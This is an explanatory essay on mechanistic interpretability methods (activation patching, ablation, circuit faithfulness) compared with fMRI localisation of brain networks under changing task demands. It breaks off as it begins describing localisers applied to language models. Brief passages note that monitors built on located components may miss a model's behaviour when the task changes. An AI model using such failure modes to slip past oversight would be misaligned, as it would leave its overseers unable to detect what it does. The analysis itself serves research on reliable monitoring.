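# Whether functions located in parts of a neural network stay there when the task changes

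## What it means to locate a function in a network

Mechanistic interpretability is the branch of AI research that tries to explain a neural network's behaviour from the computations inside it. In much of this work, researchers take an ability of a language model, such as adding two numbers or supplying the right name at the end of a sentence, and search for the parts of the network that produce it. Zhang and Nanda (2024), in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, call this step localisation and define it as identifying the important components of the model. A component may be a layer, an attention head, a neuron or a connection between them.

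Locating a function usually produces a claim that component X performs function Y. The evidence tends to come from one set of prompts, often short ones built from a template, but the intended uses are much wider. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues, 2025) lists goals for the field that include monitoring AI systems for signs of dangerous cognition, editing a model's internals to change its behaviour, and predicting what a model will do in unseen situations. An engineer may therefore find a component using easy inputs, then monitor, edit or remove it while the model works on hard ones. The original evidence doesn't show whether the component still performs the same function on the hard inputs.

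### How a transformer processes text

Nearly all large language models are transformers, which take a text and predict what comes next. A transformer first cuts the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and replaces each token with a vector, a list of hundreds or thousands of numbers. These vectors then pass through a stack of layers, each containing attention heads and multilayer perceptron (MLP) neurons.

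Attention heads move information between tokens. For a given token, a head computes a weight for that token and each earlier one, takes a weighted average of information drawn from them, and adds the result to the token's vector. This lets a head at the last word of a sentence bring in a name from ten words back. MLP neurons work on one token at a time. A neuron computes a weighted sum of the numbers in the token's vector and passes it through a non-linear function. The output, called the neuron's activation, determines how much of a fixed vector the neuron adds to the token's vector.

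Heads and neurons both add to what is already there. For one token, write h(l) for its vector after layer l, a(l) for the combined output of that layer's heads and f(l) for the output of its neurons. Then

h(l) = h(l − 1) + a(l) + f(l)

Researchers call this running sum the residual stream. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes it as a communication channel that all the layers use but that does no processing itself. After the last layer, the model converts the final token's vector into a score, called a logit, for each token in its vocabulary. The token with the highest logit is the model's top prediction for the next token.

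Even an old model has many places to search. GPT-2 XL, which OpenAI released in 2019, has 1,200 attention heads and 307,200 MLP neurons across its 48 layers.

Because the residual stream is a sum, a researcher can remove one head's term and see what changes. But every later component receives the sum as input, so removing a term also alters how those components behave. Neurons also have to share the stream's limited dimensions. Elhage and colleagues calculate that halfway up a 50-layer model, the layers below contain a hundred times as many neurons as the stream has dimensions.

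A feature is a property of the input that the network represents in its activations. *A Practical Review of Mechanistic Interpretability for Transformer-Based Language Models* (Rai, Zhou and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of the token "dog", whose features might include "animal" and "pet". A circuit is a small set of components and connections said to carry out one task. One of the simplest has two heads and continues repeated text. When the first fragment of a name that has already appeared turns up again, one head has recorded which fragment followed it last time, and the other raises the logit of that fragment.

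### What a localisation claim asserts

The claim that a certain attention head picks out the name that should come next, for example, can mean at least three things, and evidence for one is not evidence for the others.

Researchers who locate a function in an attention head may mean only that the head is active during the task. To show this, they compare its activations on task inputs with its activations on other inputs. Localisers in brain imaging, which contrast two conditions to find responsive regions, give the same kind of correlational evidence. Sharkey and colleagues note that the inputs that most excite a component often suggest a plausible description of it, even when the component is an arbitrarily chosen direction in activation space.

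A stronger claim is that the task fails without the head. Researchers test this by intervening in the network, so the evidence is causal, but it may not show what the head does. If a head detects that the text is in English, removing it might ruin many tasks, but it would be odd to say the head performs all of them.

The strongest claim is that the head performs the same operation wherever the model uses it. Only this claim would justify relying on the head in new conditions. *Causal Abstraction* (Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues, 2023) gives a theory of what such a claim requires. The researcher writes a simple algorithm, matches each of its variables to a part of the network, and checks whether interventions on the network have the effects the algorithm predicts.

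Suppose a hypothetical model adds three numbers, and we think one component holds the sum of the first two. We can test this by running the model on 1 + 2 + 4 while replacing the component's activation with the one it had on 3 + 5 + 6. If the hypothesis is right, the component now holds 8 and the model should answer 8 + 4 = 12, which is not the correct answer to either sum. An answer of 12 would be much better evidence about what the component does than the model failing when the component is removed.

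Even this test covers only the sums that researchers ran. In *Attribution Patching*, Nanda distinguishes specific work, which explains a component on one distribution of text, from general work, which explains it well enough to predict its behaviour on other distributions. He thinks basically all circuit research on transformers leans towards specific work, because its main methods require researchers to choose a set of prompts first. There is also reason to expect components to have more than one function, since Sharkey and colleagues cite evidence that individual neurons and attention heads respond to several unrelated features.

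### Ablation and patching on one pair of prompts

Nanda works through the standard methods on the prompt "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave the bag to". The right continuation is "Mary". Researchers call this the clean prompt. The corrupted prompt is identical except that Mary now gives the bag, so the right continuation becomes "John". The usual yardstick is the logit difference, here the logit of "Mary" minus the logit of "John". In GPT-2 Small it is about 3 on the clean prompt, and for simplicity let it be −3 on the corrupted one. (The real figures are less symmetrical. A constant bias favours "John" by about 1, and it cancels when one averages over pairs with the names swapped.)

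Ablation removes a component's contribution to see what fails. In zero ablation, the researcher runs the clean prompt and sets one head's output to zero. If the logit difference falls from 3 to 1, the head contributed 2 units on that prompt. Mean ablation replaces the output with its average over a dataset. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024) consider this slightly more principled in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, since zero has no special meaning in the network. Both methods can give later layers inputs that never occurred in training. For example, if a component's activations are spread evenly around a circle, their mean is at the centre, where no real activation falls. A drop in performance may then reflect the unusual input rather than the loss of the function, as Rai and colleagues explain.

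Activation patching replaces the head's output with the output it had on the other prompt. The steps are these:

1. Run the model on the clean prompt and save the activations.
2. Run it on the corrupted prompt, and when the computation reaches the chosen head, overwrite its output with the saved one.
3. Let the run finish and read off the logit difference.
4. Do the same for the next head.

If the patched run ends at +1, patching that one head has moved the output 4 of the 6 units from "John" to "Mary". Nanda points out that wiping out the logits would give a difference of 0, which counts as recovering half the gap in a symmetrical pair like this. Checking that the logit for "Mary" has gone up helps avoid mistaking erased logits for a partial recovery.

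The choice of prompt pair determines what the method can find. Both prompts are in English, contain the same two names and call for a name next, so components that respond only to those facts behave the same in both runs, and patching them has no effect. Patching therefore picks out only the components that help track who gave the bag. When Nanda patched the whole residual stream, one layer and position at a time, he found the information about the giver at the giver's second mention in early layers and at the final token in later ones, with a fairly sharp transition around layers 7 and 8.

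One can also patch in the opposite direction, from the corrupted run into the clean one. According to Heimersheim and Nanda, copying clean activations into the corrupted run (denoising) shows what is sufficient to restore the behaviour, while copying corrupted activations into the clean run (noising) shows what is necessary to keep it. Suppose a later component needs correct input from both A and B. Restoring A alone has no effect because B is still wrong, so denoising misses both, whereas noising finds both. If correct input from either A or B is enough, denoising finds both and noising misses them. Two studies of the same task in the same model can therefore identify different components because they patched in different directions.

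The case where either one is enough occurs in practice. Some models have backup heads, which do little until another head stops working and then take over most of its job. Heimersheim and Nanda cite an estimate that the backup makes up about 70% of the lost effect, so a head that contributes 3 units would appear to contribute only 0.9. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (2023) gives a condition for patching to be a good guide: a patch should work if and only if the patched part faithfully represents the concept in the model's own computation. Backup components are one way this condition can fail.

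Patching is also slow, since each head at each position needs its own run. For GPT-2 XL and a prompt of 100 tokens that means 120,000 runs. Attribution patching estimates all of them from two forward runs and one backward pass, the procedure that computes gradients. By Nanda's reckoning this is about 30,000 times cheaper. For each activation, the estimate is

(clean value − corrupted value) × gradient of the logit difference

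with the gradient taken on the corrupted run. Say a neuron's activation is 0.2 on the corrupted prompt and 0.8 on the clean one, and the logit difference rises by 2 for each unit of activation. The predicted effect of patching the neuron is 0.6 × 2 = 1.2. For a whole head, one adds up such products over all the numbers in its output.

Attribution patching relies on a linear estimate, but networks are highly nonlinear. If the gradient is near zero where it is measured, the estimate is also near zero, even if the real patch would change the output a lot. *Beyond Patching* (2026) describes this failure and the usual remedy, integrated gradients, which averages the gradient over a series of inputs between the corrupted and the clean one. Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues (2024) found two classes of failure in which attribution patching misses components that matter.

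In Nanda's tests on GPT-2 Small, the approximation was good for the outputs of individual heads and poor for the residual stream. Syed, Rager and Conmy (2023), in *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery*, compared estimated with true effects for the connections of a small model that completes Python documentation, and found only a weak correlation (R² = 0.27). On two of three tasks, their method still recovered known circuits better than a slower method built on real activation patching. The approximation seems usable for listing candidate components, but it is riskier for comparing an easy task with a hard one, because a component that drops off the list may be one that the estimate missed.

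### Scoring a circuit and comparing two sets

Once researchers have a candidate circuit, they test it by ablating everything else. The faithfulness score is the share of the model's behaviour that survives. Rai, Geva and Yao (2026), in *Data-Driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models*, write it as

faithfulness = (m(C) − m(∅)) / (m(G) − m(∅))

where m is the logit difference, G is the full model, C is the circuit running with everything outside it ablated, and ∅ is the empty circuit, in which every component takes its value from the corrupted prompt. In the John and Mary example m(G) = 3 and m(∅) = −3. A circuit that reaches 2.4 scores (2.4 + 3) / (3 + 3) = 0.9.

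The score can fall outside the range from 0 to 1. Some heads consistently make the right answer less likely, and a circuit that leaves them out can beat the full model. At m(C) = 3.6, for example, the score is 1.1. A circuit can also do worse than no circuit at all, for instance if it includes those heads but not the ones that outweigh them. At m(C) = −3.6 the score is −0.1. A score near 1 is therefore a little ambiguous, since the circuit may be complete or may have lost some helpful and some harmful parts in equal measure. The circuit's size also matters, and Heimersheim and Nanda would be more impressed by 80% of the performance from 1% of the components than by 90% from 10% of them.

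To compare the components found on two tasks, researchers often use the Jaccard overlap, which is the number of items in both sets divided by the number in at least one. If two sets of 100 neurons have 20 in common, they contain 100 + 100 − 20 = 180 different neurons. Their overlap is therefore 20/180, or 0.11, even though a fifth of each set is shared.

Whether 0.11 is high depends on the value expected by chance. Suppose the network has N neurons and each set contains a fraction p of them, chosen at random.

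- Each set has pN neurons.
- A given neuron lands in both sets with probability p × p, so they share about p²N.
- The number in either set is about 2pN − p²N.
- The overlap is therefore about p²N / (2pN − p²N) = p / (2 − p), which for small p is roughly p/2.

If the 100 neurons come from a network of 10,000, then p is 0.01 and the overlap expected by chance is 0.005. An overlap of 0.11 is about 22 times that. If they come from a network of only 500, an overlap of 0.11 is no more than expected by chance. The approximation p/2 becomes less accurate as p grows. For two random halves of a network, it gives 0.25, but the expected overlap is 0.33.

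Overlap above chance is easy to get, because some components are probably active on almost any text and will appear in both sets whatever the tasks are. Unequal set sizes, by contrast, lower the score, since a set of 100 components that lies wholly inside a set of 1,000 scores only 0.1.

### What can happen when the task changes

Task demand means what a task requires of the system: its difficulty, length or number of steps, format, and the kind of answer it asks for. Adding a carry to the sum 23 + 45, as in 28 + 45, makes it harder, adding digits makes it longer, and writing it in words changes its format. Suppose researchers have found a few attention heads that handle short sums in digits. When demand changes, five outcomes are possible.

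- Reuse: the same heads do the same work, for example fetching the digits of a longer sum just as they did for a short one.
- Graded engagement: the same heads contribute more or less, so that removing one costs 1 unit of logit difference on short sums and 3 on long ones.
- Recruitment: others join them, such as a head that does nothing until there is a carry.
- Substitution: others replace them, so that for sums in words the original heads can go without loss.
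- Change of role: a head that fetched digits in short sums marks the position of a column in long ones.

These five possibilities can occur in combination, and no single measurement distinguishes them all. Reuse and change of role can involve exactly the same heads, giving a Jaccard overlap of 1 in both cases, so only a test of the operation the heads perform can separate them. An overlap of 0.5 could reflect either recruitment, when a set of 100 neurons grows to 200, or partial substitution, when two sets of 150 share 100. Running each circuit on the other task's inputs helps distinguish these cases, and circuits sometimes fail even on variants of the task they were found on.

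Measurements of how much a component contributes to a task depend on the unit used. Heimersheim and Nanda point out that a component adding 2 to a logit can raise the probability of that answer by 1 percentage point or by 40, depending on the starting probability. Harder tasks usually have a different starting probability, so a head might seem to contribute more to them when its effect is measured in probabilities, even if it adds the same amount to the logit.

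The outcomes differ considerably in how serious they are for anyone acting on a localisation. After recruitment, removing the original heads may disable only part of the ability. After substitution, a monitor on those heads can miss the behaviour it was built to detect. A change of role is possibly the worst case for editing, because the edit still affects hard inputs, but not in the way the engineer tested.

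## How human brain networks respond when a task gets harder

Neuroscientists have been assigning functions to parts of the brain for much longer than researchers have been doing so for language models, so they have had more time to see whether those assignments hold when the task changes. Most of their evidence is correlational, but some experiments keep the stimuli fixed and change only what people have to do with them, which tests task demand more cleanly than giving people harder material.

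### What functional MRI measures

Functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI) tracks neural activity through its effect on the blood. When neurons in a patch of brain become more active, the patch receives more extra oxygen-rich blood than they use. Blood that carries oxygen disturbs a magnetic field less than blood that doesn't, so the scanner records a slightly stronger signal. It records a separate signal for each voxel, a small block of tissue. In *The language network responds robustly to sentences across tasks* (Gao, Cheung and colleagues, 2026), for example, voxels measured about 2 × 2 × 4 mm and the scanner took an image every two seconds. A block of that size contains hundreds of thousands of neurons.

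The blood responds slowly, reaching its peak roughly five seconds after the neurons do. Researchers therefore work out in advance how the signal in a voxel would rise and fall if the voxel responded to a given condition, and then fit the recording as a sum of such curves. With two conditions, sentences and nonwords, the model is

signal(t) = β_S × S(t) + β_N × N(t) + drift + noise

S(t) and N(t) are the predicted curves, and β_S and β_N are the numbers that make the sum fit best. Researchers call β_S the voxel's response to sentences. It is relative to a baseline, usually the periods when the person is only looking at the screen, so a response can be negative.

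### Picking out regions with a localiser

A voxel that responds to sentences could be responding to their meaning, but also to the shapes of the letters or the effort of staying awake. A localiser deals with this by subtracting a second condition that ideally has everything except the function of interest. For language, the usual second condition is a list of pronounceable nonwords. Gao and colleagues made theirs by altering the words of real sentences, so that one about earthquake waves turned into a string beginning "knornepts gowled tror". Finding the language regions of one person then takes four steps:

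1. Scan the person reading both sentences and nonwords.
2. For every voxel, compute t = (β_S − β_N) / standard error, which is large when the voxel reliably prefers sentences.
3. Inside each of a few broad search areas, known as parcels, keep the 10% of voxels with the highest t.
4. Measure how those voxels respond to each condition, using data that played no part in choosing them.

Without the fresh data in step 4, the result would be partly circular. Suppose none of the 1,000 voxels in a parcel has a real preference. By chance, the top 100 would still have an average t of about 1.75 in the scan used to select them, but about 0 in a new scan.

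The parcels came from the scans of 220 people and are deliberately roomy, because language regions lie in slightly different places in different brains. Benn, Ivanova and colleagues (2023), in *The language network is not engaged in object categorization*, point out that voxels at the same anatomical position in the frontal lobe may be specific to language in one person and serve general purposes in another. Averaging a group of brains position by position blurs the two together. (Researchers have since borrowed the localiser for language models.)

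A weakness of the method is that step 3 always selects 10% of the parcel. The researcher therefore decides the size of the region, and can find out only in step 4 if the chosen voxels do nothing special.

### The language network and the multiple-demand network

The sentence contrast identifies the language network, a set of areas mainly in the left frontal and temporal lobes. According to Gao and colleagues, the network is active when people produce or understand language, whether written, spoken or signed. Other researchers have found it with similar contrasts in speakers of 45 languages.

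The multiple-demand network needs a different localiser because it is defined by its response to difficulty. Gao and colleagues had people watch squares light up in a 3 × 4 grid and then recognise the pattern. Participants had to remember four locations in the easy version and eight in the hard one. The regions more active in the hard version were in the frontal and parietal lobes of both hemispheres and in part of the anterior cingulate cortex, on the inner surface of the brain.

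John Duncan gave the network its name, and in 2013 Evelina Fedorenko, Duncan and Nancy Kanwisher reported that quite small regions of frontal and parietal cortex respond to a broad range of demands. A standard example is the Stroop task, in which people see the word "red" in blue ink and must name the ink color. *Not All Stroop-Type Tasks Are Alike* (Müller, Cieslik and colleagues, 2024) lists the regions that become more active when word and ink conflict, and these are largely the ones that respond to a fuller grid. The review *Task-induced brain activity in aphasic stroke patients* (Geranmayeh, Brownsett and Wise, 2014) notes that the network is active very little during habitual tasks.

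The language and multiple-demand networks lie next to each other in the left frontal lobe, which has caused a good deal of confusion about Broca's area, the classic speech region there. Geranmayeh and colleagues describe a study that found some parts of Broca's area active only in language tasks and others active in every task tested. Tasks that seem verbal can also engage the multiple-demand network rather than the language network. Benn and colleagues asked healthy adults to sort objects into categories such as animals or yellow things, partly to test the idea that people rely on the word "yellow" to keep their attention on colour. The language network responded little during either kind of sorting, while the multiple-demand network did respond.

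### The same kind of sentence under six tasks

Gao and colleagues tested whether the language network stays in the same place when people have to do something with what they read. They scanned 52 young adults, who each completed three to five versions of the reading task. Every version showed twelve-word sentences and lists of nonwords, one item at a time for 400 milliseconds each. They rotated the materials across versions so that no set of sentences was used in only one version.

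| Version | What people read | What they had to do | People |
|---|---|---|---|
| Button press | One sentence | Press a button when a picture of a finger appears | 52 |
| Hard memory probe | One sentence | Say whether a given word was anywhere in it | 38 |
| Easy memory probe | One sentence | Say whether a given word was the last one | 37 |
| Button press, more text | A question and its answer | Press a button | 19 |
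| Comprehension question | One sentence, then a question about it | Answer yes or no | 48 |
| Sentiment judgement | A question and its answer | Judge the content positive or negative | 37 |

In the first three versions, the nonwords came with the same task as the sentences. In the other three, the nonwords always came with the hard memory probe, because one can't ask a comprehension question about nonsense.

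The first result concerns location. Gao and colleagues used each version as a localiser and measured how far the resulting sets of voxels coincided, with a score called the Dice coefficient:

Dice = 2 × (voxels in both sets) / (voxels in set A + voxels in set B)

The average overlap was 0.59 between two runs of the same task by one person, 0.50 between runs of two different tasks by one person, and only 0.13 between two people doing the same task. The equivalent Jaccard values are about 0.42, 0.33 and 0.07.

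Within one person, the selected voxels overlap by 0.59 when the task is repeated and by 0.50 when it changes. If every voxel were measured perfectly, repeating a task would give an overlap of 1, so noise and chance variation between scans lower the overlap by 0.41, and changing the task lowers it by only a further 0.09. That further drop is statistically significant, and slightly different voxels do seem to respond under different tasks. Between people, the overlap is close to the 0.10 expected from two random selections of 10% of the same parcel, so one person's exact voxels are almost no help in predicting another's.

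Under all six tasks, the left-hemisphere language network also responded several times more strongly to sentences than to nonwords, whichever task version was used to locate it. The response to sentences grew somewhat with demand, though. It was higher for the hard memory probe than for the easy one, and higher for comprehension questions and sentiment judgements than for a button press after a similar amount of text. Gao and colleagues can't tell whether this is because attention amplifies the network's response or because people silently repeat a sentence when they expect to be asked about it, which would mean the network was simply processing more language. They lean towards the second explanation, which seems reasonable because the tasks with the largest increases also give people the most reason to go back over the text.

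The task affected the multiple-demand network much more. Every task that required more than a button press raised the network's response to sentences, compared with pressing a button after the same amount of text. Across the twelve combinations of stimulus and task, the response was higher where people made more errors. The relation with response times was weaker and not significant in either hemisphere, although the paper's discussion describes both errors and response times as reliable predictors.

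Errors did not predict the language network's response across the twelve combinations. But that analysis mixes sentences with nonwords, which the network hardly responds to however hard they are. Among the sentence conditions, the response was higher where accuracy was lower, so the language network is somewhat sensitive to difficulty.

Gao and colleagues also compared the fine pattern of activity across voxels by correlating patterns from separate runs. In the left language network, patterns for sentences were more alike than patterns for nonwords by 0.36 on a transformed correlation scale, while having an active task rather than a button press increased similarity by only 0.13. In the left half of the multiple-demand network, having a task had the larger effect, at 0.28 compared with 0.11 for sentences.

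A final analysis used a classifier trained on activity patterns from 21 participants. It distinguished sentences from nonwords with 69% accuracy using the language network and 56% using the multiple-demand network (chance is 50%). It identified which of three tasks a person was doing with 42% accuracy using the multiple-demand network and 40% using the language network (chance is 33%). The paper concludes that the multiple-demand network strongly encodes the task, but a lead of two percentage points is weak support for that. The evidence from response sizes is much better.

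The language network is a case of reuse with some graded engagement, and the multiple-demand network joins it when people have a task to do. This evidence comes from isolated sentences and short exchanges, in which nobody had to follow an argument, make a plan or work out who a pronoun referred to. The language network's stability seems to require that people pay attention to the words, since Gao and colleagues cite experiments in which its activity dropped substantially when a demanding visual task drew attention elsewhere.

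### When more difficulty brings no more activity

A task can be difficult in several ways, and the multiple-demand network does not respond to all of them. Smith, Mitchell and Duncan (2019), in *The effect of rule retrieval on activity in the default mode network*, gave 42 people two sorting tasks, one with two possible answers and one with six. A person might sort animals into birds and mammals, and words by which of six vowels they contained. People were slower with six options but no less accurate, and they got about 98% right overall. Even so, the multiple-demand network was more active with six options, while parts of the default mode network, which tends to be active when people are resting or thinking about something else, were less active.

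Wen, Mitchell and Duncan (2018) reported the opposite combination in *Response of the multiple-demand network during simple stimulus discriminations*. They showed 40 people a cloud of moving dots for a fifth of a second and asked whether it was drifting left or right. At the easiest of six levels, 85% of the dots moved together, and at the hardest only 10% did. In a second version, the target dots stayed easy to read but the distractors around them grew brighter. From the easiest level to the hardest, accuracy fell from 93.5% to 63.0% and people took longer to answer. Yet activity in the multiple-demand network barely changed, and in the first version the effect of difficulty was not significant. When 24 other people had to apply more complicated rules linking each direction to a button, activity showed the usual rise.

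Wen and colleagues explain this with an older distinction between resource-limited and data-limited tasks. Concentrating harder helps with a resource-limited task, but not with a data-limited one, because the necessary information isn't there. A task that shows someone almost random dots for a fifth of a second is data-limited. On this view, the network's activity reflects how much control a person applies, and people apply more only where it is likely to help. That would also fit earlier reports, cited by Wen and colleagues, that activity levels off or falls again as a task approaches the impossible.

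Wen and colleagues modelled activity as lasting from the moment the dots appear until the person answers, so a longer decision does not by itself count as a stronger response. Two earlier studies of moving dots had treated every trial as a brief event. If neurons fire at the same rate for two seconds rather than one, the blood response is roughly twice as large, and in that kind of model longer activity would look like stronger activity. The finding of Wen and colleagues is therefore about intensity, and the network might still do more work in total on the harder dots by working for longer. Smith and colleagues modelled duration in the same way and did find an increase, so the choice of model doesn't explain the difference between the two results.

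Together, these three experiments make it hard to measure demand by either errors or response times. The multiple-demand response rose along with errors in one study, rose without an increase in errors in another, and stayed nearly flat in the third while errors increased sharply.

### Specialisation at low demand

Regions of the multiple-demand network behave differently from one another, and how different they appear depends on how hard the task is. Müller and colleagues summarise work by Shashidhara and colleagues, who started with a simple spatial maze, then made it more complex, added time pressure, and offered a reward. With these changes, activity spread to more of the network until all of it was involved.

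At low demand, the regions look more specialised. An easy verbal task, for example, may engage mainly the left side of the network. As the load increases, regions on the right also become active, even though the task is still verbal. Müller and colleagues suggest that the selective pattern reflects the task's particular rules and stimuli, while the broad pattern reflects a need to combine many elements into one plan.

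Task difficulty can change which functions a researcher assigns to each region. A researcher who tested only easy tasks might conclude that a region on the left handles verbal rules and one on the right handles spatial rules. Another who tested only hard tasks would find both regions active in all of them and conclude that neither is specialised. Both would be describing their data correctly, but neither conclusion would hold at the other level of difficulty.

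It is less clear whether the extra regions are inactive when the task is easy. Imaging maps usually leave out any region whose response fails a statistical threshold. If a region's response is 0.1 on an easy task and 0.4 on a hard one, and the study can only detect responses above 0.2, the region will appear only on the map for the hard task. Recruitment of a new region and a stronger response in one that was already active can therefore produce the same pair of maps. To tell them apart, researchers would have to show that the response on the easy task is close to zero, which takes much more data than failing to detect it.

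The arrangement of trials can also affect which brain areas are active. Müller and colleagues mention a comparison of two Stroop studies, one of which mixed conflicting and non-conflicting trials while the other presented them in separate blocks. Only 26% of the active voxels overlapped, though some of the mismatch may have other causes because these were separate studies.

In some regions, difficulty changes the direction of the response. Wang, Krieger-Redwood and colleagues (2024) compared four tasks in *The Brain's Topographical Organization Shapes Dynamic Interaction Patterns That Support Flexible Behavior*. One group remembered locations in a grid and added numbers, which had one digit in the easy condition and two in the hard one. Another group saw pairs of words and judged whether the two things shared a colour or shape, and a week later whether they went together in meaning. Ratings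 from 30 other people determined how hard each pair was. For example, puma and lion go together much more obviously than cow and whale.

Wang and colleagues then looked at subdivisions of the frontal and parietal regions. One part of the control network became more active as each of the four tasks got harder. An adjacent part of the dorsal attention network, which directs attention towards whatever a person is looking for, did the same when people remembered locations, did sums or matched features. But when they judged whether words were related in meaning, its activity fell as the decisions got harder.

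Both verbal tasks used the same word pairs, so the words themselves can't explain the reversal. In the matching task, people saw on screen which feature to look for, while in the association task they had to search their general knowledge without that guidance. The attention region probably helps when there is an external rule to follow and disengages when the answer has to come from memory, but the study measured only activity and can't establish this. A researcher who had seen only the first three tasks could easily have concluded that this region responds to difficulty.

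Even the control region, which responded consistently, was coupled with different regions in different tasks. During the grid and number tasks, its activity rose and fell mainly with that of the attention region. During the verbal tasks, it was more closely coupled to a second part of the control network, which lies nearer to memory-related areas. What the region contributes may therefore change even though its activity increases steadily with difficulty, but correlations between regions are weak evidence about the operation that any of them performs.

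### Separating a function from the effort it takes

A contrast picks up everything that differs between its two conditions, and the condition that uses the function more is often also the harder one. Gao and colleagues give an example from past language studies. People listened to sentences and answered questions about them. In the control condition, they heard speech played backwards and only had to say whether there was a beep at the end. The conditions differ in both language and the effort of answering a question, so the contrast map will include both the language network and the multiple-demand network, without showing where one ends and the other begins.

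This problem goes back to the beginnings of the field. Geranmayeh and colleagues describe an early study in which researchers subtracted brain activity during simpler word tasks from activity during tasks about meaning. They found activity in the left inferior frontal gyrus, a region that includes much of Broca's area, and interpreted this as a sign that the region helps process associations between meanings. Later researchers argued that it selects among competing meanings, or controls their retrieval, while the meanings themselves depend on more widespread brain areas.

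Subtracting the brain's response to nonwords from its response to sentences helps keep the multiple-demand network off a map of the language system. Gao and colleagues found that this network responded more to nonwords than to sentences when the task was the same for both, perhaps because nonsense is harder to read and remember. The subtraction therefore gives a negative value in those regions. Comparing sentences with a blank screen instead would have included the network, because every sentence condition with an active task raised its activity above baseline.

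Geranmayeh and colleagues list three ways to handle difficulty when it is a nuisance variable. The first is to choose materials so that people are equally fast and make equally many errors in both conditions. However, the stimuli may then no longer be typical, and some functions are so demanding by nature that no fair match exists. Conditions matched on one measure can also still differ in effort. In the experiment by Smith and colleagues, accuracy was the same with two options and with six, but the multiple-demand response differed.

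When matching fails, researchers can regress out response time or error rate, which means adding it to the statistical model and examining what remains. Geranmayeh and colleagues describe a study in which people decided whether strings of letters were words. They were fastest for concrete words, slower for abstract ones and slowest for nonwords. The main analysis included response time to isolate the effect of word type. In a separate analysis of response time itself, slower answers were associated with more activity in much of what is now called the multiple-demand network.

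Regression works well only if response time varies a lot within each condition. If nearly all slow trials belong to one condition, the model can't tell whether the time or the condition is responsible. When the correlation between the two is r, the variance of the estimated condition effect grows by a factor of

1 / (1 − r²)

At r = 0.9 that is about 5.3, so a study would need more than five times as many trials to be equally precise. The usual version also assumes that activity rises linearly with response time, which is doubtful if activity levels off on very hard trials. And if the function being studied is what slows people down, regressing out response time also removes part of that function's signal.

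The last option is to discard the scans from slow trials, which requires a design in which every trial can be analysed on its own. Discarding them removes more data from the hard condition than from the easy one. If 40 of 100 hard trials are too slow but only 5 of 100 easy ones are, the comparison is between nearly all of the easy trials and the easiest 60% of the hard ones, so it leaves out brain activity on the hardest trials.

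All three remedies suit a researcher who wants to locate language or memory and treats effort as a confound. They are much less useful for finding out what changes when a task gets harder, because they remove the effect of difficulty. A study that matches or regresses out demand may miss regions that become active only when demand is high, and report that nothing has changed. Gao and colleagues' approach seems better for this purpose. They identified each network separately in each person and, in part of the experiment, varied the stimulus and the task independently, so they could tell which of the two each network responded to.

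### Practice and larger samples

Practice can also make a task easier without changing the task. In a study published in the *Journal of Cognitive Neuroscience* in June 2026, Cox and colleagues taught people to sort pictures of unfamiliar cars, made by morphing car designs into one another. The conference abstract for this work, *Extensive experience remodels neural task circuitry to increase automaticity of categorization*, reports more than 30,000 training trials on a mobile app over 5 to 10 weeks, which is at least 400 decisions a day.

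The researchers hypothesized that the prefrontal cortex can handle only one such decision at a time, and that enough practice moves the sorting elsewhere. They tested this with rapid adaptation, a method that relies on neurons responding less to a second picture if they don't distinguish it from the first. A region that distinguishes the two categories should therefore respond less when two cars shown in quick succession belong to the same category than when they don't. Scans before and after training suggested that the sorting had moved from prefrontal to temporal cortex, further back in the brain. People also became better at sorting while doing a second task.

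*Your Brain Can Rewire Itself to Allow True Multitasking* (Nield, 2026) reports that the study had only 11 participants and that its finding needs replication. In *This Study Does Not Show That We Can Multitask*, the blogger Pedro (2026) objects to headlines like this one because participants acquired one automatic skill, sorting cars, and not a general ability to do two demanding things at once. Cox, quoted by Georgetown University, similarly says that two tasks become compatible only if people can train fully separate circuits for them, and that texting while driving will never qualify.

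Less frontal activity after practice does not by itself show that a function has moved. *Tactile-to-Visual Cross-Modal Transfer of Texture Categorisation Following Training* reports that after people learned to sort textures, activity was lower in many regions, including the dorsolateral prefrontal cortex and the parietal regions that respond to effort. Only one region, at the back of the left hemisphere, became more active. The simplest explanation is that the task had become easier. Showing that a function has moved requires evidence that a new region has begun to distinguish the categories, which is why Cox and colleagues used adaptation. *Emergence of category-level sensitivities in non-native speech sound learning* discusses a similar proposal for speech, that sensitivity to newly learned sounds appears first in the frontal lobe and only later in temporal areas.

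If the result on cars holds up, it comes closer to substitution than any other result in this literature, and it occurred with the same stimuli and instructions throughout. A map made from beginners would then show the wrong location for experts. Many imaging experiments teach people a new task shortly before the scan, so their maps may reflect how the brain handles novelty more than how it performs a familiar skill.

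The extent of a brain network is also not fully settled. In *The brain's language network is more extensive than previously thought*, the science writer Trafton (2026) describes a study by Agata Wolna, Fedorenko and others that pooled scans from more than 700 people. The study identified 17 more regions that respond to language, scattered over the cerebral cortex, the hippocampus and the cerebellum. They take up about 5% of the brain's volume. Researchers don't yet know what most of them contribute.

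With that many people, much weaker responses become detectable. Suppose a region responds more strongly to sentences by an average of only 0.2 standard deviations of the variation between people. Multiplying 0.2 by the square root of the number of people gives an expected group t value of 0.8 for 16 people, 1.4 for 52 and 5.3 for 700. With a typical threshold of about 3, only the largest study would probably detect the region, although its response is the same in all three. Localisers that search only inside fixed parcels can't find the region at any sample size if no parcel covers it.

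Statistical sensitivity only partly explains the smaller map. Fedorenko told Trafton that her early studies often showed activity outside the classic areas, and that she had tried to include it in her first papers. Other researchers objected that everyone knew those were not language areas.

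## Mapping language models with the methods of brain imaging

A language model is in some ways easier to study than a person. A researcher can read every activation exactly, repeat a run without scanner noise, and remove any unit to see what fails. Several groups have therefore applied localisers from brain imaging to language models. A localiser contrasts responses to two conditions to find the units that respond more to one of them, and the groups used ablation to check the units it found.

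### Sentences and nonwords

AlKhamissi, Tuckute and colleagues (2024), in *The LLM Language Network*, used the sentence localiser almost unchanged. They gave 18 models 240 sentences and 240 lists of nonwords from the materials neuroscientists show to people, and cut the inputs to 12 tokens so that the two conditions had similar lengths. Each unit was one number in the residual stream after a given layer, so a model with 32 layers and vectors of 4,096 numbers has 131,072 units. They scored each unit as imaging researchers score a voxel, with t, the difference between its mean responses to the two conditions divided by the standard error. They called the 1% of units with the highest t, or 1,310 units in this example, the model's language network.

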